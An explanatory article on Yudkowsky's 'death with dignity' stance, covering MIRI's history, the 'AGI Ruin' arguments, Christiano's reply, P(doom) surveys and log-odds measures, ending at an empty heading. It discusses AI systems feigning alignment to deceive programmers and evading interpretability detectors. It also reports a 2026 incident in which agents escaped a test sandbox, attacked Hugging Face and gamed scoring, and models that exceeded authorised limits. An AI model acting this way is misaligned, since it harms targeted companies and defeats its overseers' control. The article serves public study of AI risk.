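# The "death with dignity" stance toward existential risk from AI

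## What is the "death with dignity" stance, and where does it come from?

"Death with dignity" is an attitude toward the risk that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, set it out on 1 April 2022 in a post on LessWrong, an online forum about careful reasoning and AI. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive the arrival of advanced AI, and that people working on the problem should stop relying emotionally on survival and try to help humanity "die with dignity". He defined dignity as an improvement in humanity's odds of survival, even if those odds remain poor. Somebody who adopts the stance therefore keeps working on the problem without expecting to succeed.

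Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Yudkowsky fears that somebody will build AGI before anybody knows how to align it.

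People in the field often summarize their view of this danger as P(doom), their estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The survey paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. Yudkowsky wrote for people near the top of that range. His advice assumes a high P(doom), but readers who reject that estimate can still ask whether the advice would be good if the estimate were right.

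### MIRI up to 2022

Yudkowsky's post was titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Malo Bourgon, then its chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) that the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment.

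From about 2006 to 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly built communities, including the "rationality community" that gathers on LessWrong. It also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the 2012 summit. It then shifted from public outreach toward mathematical research.

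In 2017 MIRI started a more engineering-heavy programme and kept most of it private. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said the part that excited him most was a search for new foundations for alignable AI that avoided gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small corrections that trains modern neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive.

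MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own programme and remained pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen. Some staff left. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had recently received large grants, but it held no winter fundraiser because it wanted more solid plans before making its case to donors. At the end of 2020, MIRI had money and researchers, but its leaders were still looking for a plan they could believe in. MIRI spent part of the next two years in long written conversations with other people working on AI risk, and the phrase "death with dignity" appears in those conversations months before the April post.

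### The phrase in 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions about AGI from anonymous invited guests in a chat room, and MIRI published a lightly edited transcript that November. One guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were their dictator. He said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He could only suggest hoping for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that makes the problem easier than his own model implied, and preparing for it without knowing what form it would take. He said that preparation probably looks like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events that is most likely according to a person's best model, and Yudkowsky's was that everybody dies. His reason was that people who do better on the mainline are better placed to use a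 miracle if one comes.

Another guest asked what this would look like in practice. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that national security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch, and that AGI companies might publish less, or coordinate with one another instead of racing. He wasn't sure that any of this was feasible, and he thought none of it would save anyone without technical progress on alignment. He was more definite about wanting a way to run sizeable machine-learning projects in private, with trustworthy people, because any world that received a miracle would plausibly need one to exploit the miracle.

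Elsewhere in that winter's conversations, he used dignity as a kind of grade for how competently people behave on the way to disaster. In one scenario, an early AI system begins to avoid actions that its operators would notice and dislike. In the outcome he expected, the operators are pleased with how well it behaves. With what he called an unrealistic amount of dignity, they recognise the warning, back off and try to align the system, but still fail. He also considered it undignified to see bad behaviour in a safety test and proceed anyway, and even less dignified never to have thought of running one.

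Both uses remain in the 2022 post, and they are consistent. In the scenario, the operators who heed a warning still die, but they are also the ones who would have had a chance if the problem had turned out easier than expected.

### What the 2022 post asks of its readers

Jeffrey Ladish, who disliked the framing, gave a fair outline of the argument in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). With the emotional part spelled out a little more, it has three steps:

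1. Humanity is very unlikely to survive, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work.
2. The right aim is still to raise the odds of survival as far as possible.
3. The feeling to attach to that aim is dignity, since a person who depends emotionally on success will probably be disappointed.

The first step is a forecast and the second is a goal, and neither was new for MIRI. The post added the third, which is psychological advice. Yudkowsky worried that if a great effort moves the chance of survival from roughly 0% to roughly 0%, people may find it hard to see why they should bother. He proposed that they count the improvement itself as the achievement. He measured it using the logarithm of the odds, so that doubling a tiny chance counts as a real gain.

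His main example is the work of Chris Olah, a researcher who tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected this research, at the pace it was going, to let somebody at the AI company DeepMind give a highly speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He expected management to carry on despite the warning, but still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after such a warning than without one. Failing that, it would be more dignified if somebody had at least tried to produce the warning and failed because of a last-minute change in the system's design. He judged MIRI's record the same way. It had not solved alignment, but he found that less sad than an ending in which nobody had seriously tried and people were left to wonder whether trying would have been enough.

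A reader who accepts the post keeps doing whatever improves the odds of survival, takes some pride in it, and still believes what the evidence supports about the likely outcome. Yudkowsky also forbids things like lying to keep people calm or building plans on a convenient assumption. He admits to a "real subtext" that if enough people add enough dignity, and his model turns out to be wrong in a helpful direction, humanity might survive. He immediately tells readers not to get their hearts set on it.

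### How much of it was a joke

The post's April 1 date caused lasting confusion, some of which Yudkowsky invited. The post is written as answers to an imagined reader, who asks in the sixth question, Q6, whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but then partly takes this back, calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the reader asks how to decide which to believe, he replies that they should work out what is true. Just before Q6, he explains that he wants to leave an "easy line of retreat" for people who might react badly to the message, and the joke can be read as that retreat.

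Many readers could not tell whether the April Fools' Day post was serious. One complained that the date gave Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support, and that a post announcing a new strategy contained nothing about what MIRI would do differently. Rob Bensinger, who led MIRI's communications, wrote a reply that Yudkowsky and Soares both reviewed and endorsed. As far as he knew, only the title and the answer to Q6 were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high P(doom) nor a way of framing one's feelings is a strategy. The answer to Q6 was a joke because it half pretends that the rest of the post is one. Bensinger denied that the post was a preview of something to say later. He said Yudkowsky meant it when he wrote it, apart from some loose phrasing such as "0%" for a very small chance.

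This account is well supported. The post's author endorses it, and the September 2021 chat contains the same phrase with the same justification, in a serious discussion. The substance also reappears in Bourgon's 2024 update, which lists among the main points MIRI had tried to communicate that both giving up and retreating into optimistic assumptions would be mistakes. The complaint about presentation is harder to dismiss. In the comments on that update, one reader still called the 2022 post a fake strategy announcement, and another defended MIRI's honesty but conceded that the post had been "needlessly confusing".

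### What MIRI did and did not endorse

Bensinger also addressed several possible readings of the title. He called it obviously false that MIRI had given up on reducing existential risk, or that it had made pessimism part of its identity and would refuse to update if things improved. He said MIRI would not require present or future researchers to think in terms of death with dignity, because it did not dictate their P(doom) or how they motivated themselves.

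He did confirm that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low and would run the organisation accordingly. He did not think this was a big change. In 2014, a newspaper had paraphrased Soares as seeing only a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares's estimate later rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him, and then fell again. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky published when he did because he and Soares had grown even more pessimistic, were less sure which actions would help, and had come to think that candid conversation across the field was one of the likelier routes to a good outcome.

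Bensinger also rejected the reading that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below about 5%. He cited a survey he had run about a year earlier among people working on long-term AI risk, in which five MIRI respondents answered the second question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Those figures are probabilities of failure. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Besides extinction, this includes futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had. It leaves out harm from AI systems that do exactly what a malicious user wants, which P(doom) as a whole would include. If one treats the remainder as the chance of avoiding this kind of failure, the five answers become 34%, 30%, 30%, 4% and 2%.

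Three of the five were therefore well above the 5% line, which refutes the claim that everybody was below it. Their answers don't show much about MIRI as a whole, because Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people there, and he warned that those who answered might be more or less pessimistic than their colleagues. Still, the median answer to the same question among all 44 respondents, who came from several organisations, was 30%, and even the least worried of the five at MIRI gave a figure more than twice as high.

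### Why the stance is neither end-of-life care nor resignation

Most people know the phrase from debates about assisted dying. A letter in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, defended the state's 2019 "Death with Dignity" bill by arguing that people who choose to end their lives this way deserve honour, not contempt. A columnist in The Catholic Register objected that supporters of assisted suicide had "usurped" the term. The two sides disagree about how a person should meet death and whether they may hasten it. For both, dignity concerns how the dying are treated and remembered, and doesn't depend on making death less likely.

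On Yudkowsky's definition, dignity depends only on improving the odds of survival. An exhausting and unsuccessful attempt to prevent the end would earn a civilisation some dignity if it had improved those odds, but being calm, comfortable and well cared for at the end would not in itself earn any. The borrowed phrase therefore suggests acceptance to a new reader, although Yudkowsky uses it to describe resistance.

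Yudkowsky anticipated that readers might take dying with dignity to mean accepting that death is certain and no longer fighting a hopeless battle, and he addresses this in Q1. He answers "Don't be ridiculous" and asks how that would increase the log odds of Earth's survival. He also refuses to hide his regret at the death of his planet.

The rest of the answer is less defiant. He says that he fought hardest when survival seemed closer to an even chance, that this burned him out to some degree, and that he is now taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard, which he thinks he has earned. Anyone who fights slightly longer dies with slightly more dignity, but he sets no minimum and does not ask for maximum effort all the time. The stance rules out giving up but lets each person decide how much effort to make.

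## Why do its advocates think survival is unlikely?

Yudkowsky spent little of the 2022 post arguing that humanity is doomed. He did carry the story of the warning from Olah's research a little further, to explain why it would save nobody:

1. Managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows. A researcher who can see that a system might be planning to kill people still has no method for building one that isn't.
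2. The managers have reasons to carry on. They can't be certain that the warning is right, rival projects are close behind, and if the gloomiest view is correct then nothing they do will help anyway.
3. If they stop after all, somebody else continues. Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind and Anthropic both backing off, and Facebook AI Research, a laboratory of the company now called Meta, destroying the world perhaps a year later.

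The last step matters most, because it means the outcome hardly depends on how any one company behaves. A campaigner who persuades the two most careful laboratories gains about a year. Yudkowsky therefore denied that the main problem was getting people to listen.

Yudkowsky expected to be wrong about many things, since AGI is new territory, but he took little hope from this because he thought such errors usually make a hard engineering problem harder. In his comparison, when an engineer has misunderstood something basic about rockets, the prototype usually explodes earlier than anyone feared rather than flying exactly where it should on half the fuel. The comparison is a good one if survival, like a rocket flight, requires many parts to work at once, because an unknown fact then has many ways to cause failure. It is weaker if there are several separate routes to survival, since a surprise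 might then open one that nobody had counted on.

### The technical case in "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022, two months after the post, Yudkowsky published a fuller case as "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". MIRI's later edition, *AGI ruin*, adds a new introduction and keeps his numbered points. He sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful, useful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would consider alignment solved if anyone survived. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that work in practice. But he expects them to run out of time and attempts before they find those methods.

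According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time anybody runs a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again. They can still learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone.

Advocates also think there is limited time to make AI safe, because the chips used to train it are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five other developers will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

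A careful laboratory can't avoid the danger by building only a weak, safe system, because that would not stop others from building a lethal one. Yudkowsky concludes that the first developer of AGI must use it for some "pivotal" task that prevents anyone else from doing so. His example is destroying all the world's AI chips, which he says he does not advocate but uses as a rough measure of the power required. A system that powerful could also kill people, so a failure on the first useful attempt could already be fatal.

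The next difficulty is that developers have to do their training where mistakes are survivable. They train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it, and they can't do that with outputs that kill or deceive the people who do the scoring. Good behaviour must therefore come from training in safe conditions and carry over to dangerous ones. Machine-learning researchers call a change of this kind a distributional shift. Yudkowsky expects this one to be very large, and he doubts that the good behaviour will survive it for several reasons:

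- Some problems may appear only at the end. A system has no real occasion to weigh up overthrowing its operators until it could succeed.
- A system may learn to look aligned in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem arises about midway through the list of alignment problems, around half of the others will first show up after it.
- A fast gain in capability could break many safeguards at the same time.

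Yudkowsky's main evidence for the last point is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, and for a long time their behaviour roughly served that goal. Late in their history, and very quickly by evolutionary standards, they developed technology such as contraception and stopped pursuing that goal. He calls this the only case in which a process like training has produced general intelligence.

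He also argues that ability should carry over to new situations better than good intentions. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. A wrong goal may cause no such failure, because many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour only in situations that training did not cover. Training can therefore make a system much better at understanding the world without bringing its goals any closer to those of its makers.

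His argument about interpretability, Olah's field, expands on the story in the April post. Even if the warning were far better than he expected, and researchers knew that a medium-strength system was planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger system without such plans. If DeepMind then refused to run the system and a competitor destroyed the world two years later, he writes, the knowledge would only have let humanity die with more dignity. If a team used the detector in training and adjusted a system until the detector stopped flagging it, some of the system's thoughts would become better and others merely harder to detect. This would explain the post's remark that the troublesome signal would soon vanish.

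These arguments depend on one another. If developers had unlimited attempts, a system's failure to keep behaving well after training would be an ordinary engineering setback. If the transition from safe systems to dangerous ones were smooth, the first critical try would resemble earlier attempts, and much of what people had learned would still apply. Paul Christiano focuses on that transition in his reply.

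### Christiano's reply

The April post had dismissed the proposals of Christiano, an alignment researcher, as far too complicated to work in time. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects no consensus about the danger before it is severe, and he thinks "don't build powerful AI systems" is the kind of policy that countries have often failed to coordinate on. He also endorses maximising log odds when things look doomed.

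Christiano also accepts that the first critical try must succeed. But he objects when Yudkowsky goes from this to a much stronger claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot, for instance by building small models of alignment failures or by trying to meet standards for interpretability that nobody can meet yet. Yudkowsky does grant that weaker systems provide information, so they disagree about how much of it will still apply later. Christiano worries more about institutions, because a company can build valuable products without solving alignment and nothing forces it to do the research first.

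He denies that developers need to make a leap from safe to dangerous conditions, because they can continue training as capability rises, so that each new system differs only a little from the last. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. A team that solves deception can then work on the problems it was hiding. A team that fails to solve it won't notice those problems, but would have failed anyway, so their late appearance barely changes the overall odds.

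Christiano finds natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because nobody steered it, and he considers animal breeding a closer one. If careful people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks humans would quite likely have kept those traits across the present range of human behaviour. He adds that the traits would plausibly break down at some level far beyond current human abilities, so by this analogy careful training would delay the problem but not remove it. The delay could still be valuable, because he expects AI systems to speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous.

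He calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the state of the field. He argues that an objection to one way of using interpretability does not show that future researchers will find no better way. He also gives little weight to MIRI's own failures, because society had spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Finally, he answers the rocket comparison by saying that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several could be enough.

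Christiano admits that he states most of his disagreements without argument. He thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and he does not claim that it is easy. His reply therefore undermines Yudkowsky's confidence more than his concern. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, lists Christiano's P(doom) as 46% and Yudkowsky's as above 95%. In September 2026, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. That warning is urgent, but it does not commit him to a probability anywhere near 95%.

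### How far estimates of P(doom) spread

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median answer as 10% and the mean as 18.3%. The median in 2023 was 5%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A typical respondent therefore took the danger seriously but thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky does.

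The survey has weaknesses. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the organisers think that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also depended on how the questions were worded. The same respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of an "AI-doomer".

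Who is asked can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending an event at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The study attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to differences in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

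The same caution applies to estimates from inside the companies. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the big laboratories. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that safety staff are overrepresented.

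Some of the spread comes from multiplication. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the question into four probabilities:

- *p*₁: AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within the period in question.
- *p*₂: It takes over the key decisions, given that it arrives.
- *p*₃: Its goals conflict with human flourishing, given that it takes over.
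- *p*₄: Its goals start out right but it can't correct them when circumstances change, given that it takes over and is aligned at first.

There are two paths to catastrophe, one through goals that are wrong from the start and one through goals that go wrong later:

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The two economists then chose values that roughly reproduce the published estimates of well-known people. The people named did not provide these values, which are the economists' own illustrations.

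| Estimate to reproduce | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, above 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 0.38% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, below 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

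Someone who has no idea about any of the four questions and answers 50% to each gets about 19%. To reach Yudkowsky's figure, one has to be nearly sure that such AI will arrive, that it will take over, and that it will have or acquire the wrong goals. "AGI Ruin" is largely an attempt to justify near-certainty about the last of these. People with different beliefs can also reach similar totals. In the table, Amodei's row lists the arrival of such AI as certain and takeover as unlikely, while Bengio's lists both at 50%.

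The published figures are rough. Growiec and Prettner give 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20%. It also notes that different people use "doom" to mean extinction, permanent loss of power or any existential catastrophe.

Definitions and arithmetic don't explain why people choose such different inputs. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its makers can control, while the other expects advanced systems to become agents with drives of their own. Safety researchers disagreed more strongly than academics with the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, averaging 1.29 compared with 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

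Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He suggests that clearer explanations would help. They may, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes their lack of concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of his sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

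*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk and identify where optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Yampolskiy and LeCun, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, but Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how gradual the transition will be. If the dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence from real systems should be able to narrow it.

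### The 2022 story and the events of 2026

The story in the April post is specific enough to compare with an incident four years later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that an outside investigation found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game the scoring.

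Yudkowsky had expected the warning to come from a speculative reading of a network's internals, which managers could explain away. This warning came from the systems' behavior, in a break-in at a real company. It supports Christiano's view that people will get useful evidence from failures before the critical try. It does not refute Yudkowsky's fear about stronger systems, because a system that could defeat its operators would have more reason to hide its intentions until it was ready.

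The prediction that managers would carry on regardless has been the least accurate. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,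 agreed.

The April post had also warned that people do not suddenly become more reasonable when they are frightened, but some people at these two companies did. Their restraint had limits, since OpenAI released an earlier model, Astra, in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Irving thought the call to slow down did not go far enough. He said the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own.

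Yudkowsky's claim that nobody would know how to fix the system has not been refuted. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was sensible but did not require knowing how to build a version that behaves. The safeguards OpenAI wants before it resumes training may provide a way to build one, or they may only contain systems whose aims remain wrong. Containment would be useful for now, but it would not answer "AGI Ruin", which concerns systems too capable for people to contain.

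The expectation that others would continue developing AI has held up best. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But the expectation was not entirely right, because Meta, whose laboratory Yudkowsky had cast as the one that ends the world, had just delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

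Opinion among researchers has since moved further toward restraint than government policy has. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The last step of Yudkowsky's argument would fail only if that preference became binding on developers who don't share it.

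## How is dignity measured?

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity. The tone is playful (he also says that anyone who earns humanity one point personally earns a hundred), but log odds are a standard tool in statistics, and commenters seriously debated whether they are the right measure.

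### Odds, log odds and bits

The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. A 20% chance of survival means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and a 50% chance means odds of 1. If *p* is the probability of survival, then

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so each extra bit means that the odds have doubled. A 50% chance has log odds of 0, a 0.1% chance has about −9.96, and a 99.9% chance has about +9.96. A world that starts at 0.1% and keeps gaining bits does as follows:

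| Bits gained | Odds of survival | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 8 to 999 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 128 to 999 | 11.4% |
| 9 | 512 to 999 | 33.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 11 | 2,048 to 999 | 67.2% |
| 14 | 16,384 to 999 | 94.3% |

The first five bits together add about 3 percentage points, and the next five add more than 47. Plotting the right-hand column against the left gives the logistic success curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep around 50%, and nearly flat again at the top.

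The same amount of dignity can therefore mean very different gains in the chance of survival. One bit raises a 0.1% chance to just under 0.2%, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points, but it raises a 50% chance to 66.7%, a gain about 167 times as large.

Yudkowsky talks about doubling the chance of survival, but in the formula one bit corresponds to doubling the odds. The two are almost the same when the chance is near zero, but they diverge as it rises. Doubling a 30% chance to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5 and adds about 1.8 bits, while doubling a 50% chance would make survival certain and add an infinite number of bits.

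Yudkowsky's "0%" is loose phrasing too, and readers couldn't tell how small a chance he meant. One had no idea whether it was more like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Bensinger wrote that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. One in 100,000 was also much lower than Bensinger's own estimate, but it didn't make him suspect a misunderstanding. One in 1,000 is about 10 bits short of even, one in 100,000 about 17, and one in a billion about 30. A project could be worth one bit in any of these cases, so people can count dignity without agreeing on the starting chance of survival, but they can't tell from the count whether they are anywhere near surviving.

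Dignity is relative to what would have happened otherwise, and it can be negative. A project that halves the odds of survival reduces humanity's dignity by one bit, however well its organisers meant. The formula is stricter than some of the post's examples. Yudkowsky credits a warning from Olah's research with dignity even though he expects nobody to know what to do about it. Under the formula, the warning adds dignity only if there is some chance it leads people to do something useful.

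### Christiano's case for counting in bits

Christiano commented that he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked valuing actions by log odds, mainly because it helps people with different forecasts talk to each other. He thought they would find it much easier to agree on whether something reduces doom by one bit than on whether it cuts doom by half. More tentatively, he thought bits give people better intuitions about the size of an effect and make it easier to compare projects.

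His example supposes that he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then make a breakthrough on a problem that both men consider very important, such as making sense of the alien knowledge an AI model has about the world. Christiano's estimate of the risk might fall to 10%, and Yudkowsky's to 98%. How impressed each of them seems depends on the measure:

| Measure of the breakthrough | Christiano (20% to 10%) | Yudkowsky (99% to 98%) |
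|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of survival gained | 10 | 1 |
| Relative cut in the risk of doom | 50% | about 1% |
| Relative rise in the chance of survival | 12.5% | 100% |
| Bits | 1.17 | 1.01 |

Measured by how much it cuts risk, the breakthrough hardly matters to Yudkowsky. Measured by the proportional rise in the chance of survival, it matters far more to him than to Christiano. The two nearly agree when the benefit is measured in bits of log odds, which avoid the discrepancy because a bit gained for survival is a bit lost for doom. Christiano concluded that people were confusing how much a piece of work helps with how likely everyone is to die anyway, and he thought the real disagreement was mostly about the latter.

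Another commenter compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Each dial has ten digits, so learning that the first digit is 3 provides log₂10, or about 3.32, bits of information. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials then needs another 6.64 bits, and someone who thinks it has ten needs about 29.9. They disagree widely about their chances of opening the lock, but they can agree on how much they have just learned. The commenter thought optimists and pessimists could agree in the same way about training AI systems on human feedback. Such training spares programmers from having to specify a system's goals by hand, and a pessimist can accept that as progress while still expecting other problems to kill everyone.

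The lock works as an illustration because of how evidence combines. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so people can discuss what one piece of evidence is worth without first settling everything else they believe. The comparison fails at the last dial, where the digit takes the picker from a one-in-ten chance to certainty. That digit still gives 3.32 bits of information about the combination, but the gain in log odds is infinite.

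Thomas Kwa, another commenter, gave a simple model in which bits are exactly the right unit. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold *T*, and that nobody knows in advance how good the research will turn out to be. Its quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, with mean *m* and spread *s*. The chance that quality exceeds the threshold is then

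*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* − *T*)/*s*))

and the natural logarithm of the odds is simply (*m* − *T*)/*s*. If a project raises the average quality by some amount *d*, it adds *d*/*s* to that figure, wherever the threshold is. Choose units in which one step of quality is worth one bit. An optimist who thinks the threshold is two steps below the current average gives survival 80%, and a pessimist who thinks it is 6.6 steps above gives it 1%. One step of improvement takes the optimist to 88.9% and the pessimist to just under 2%, and both have gained exactly one bit.

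The result depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, an improvement that raises an optimist's probability of survival from 50% to 69% is worth about 1.2 bits. The same improvement raises a pessimist's from 0.1% to 0.48%, which is worth about 2.3 bits, so the pessimist should credit the work with roughly twice as much dignity. They still disagree much less in bits than in probability, where the optimist sees a gain of 19 percentage points and the pessimist less than half a point.

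A more serious limit is that the measure removes disagreement about the starting odds but not about the work itself. Both people in the model already agree on how much the project improves the research. One commenter compared the field to plane crash survivors who know that the shore is to the west but not how far away it is. They can agree on how far they have swum even if they disagree about their chances. In AI safety, people often disagree about which direction to go. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, differ on how much interpretability research can achieve, so they would give it different numbers of bits.

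### The problem with averaging log odds

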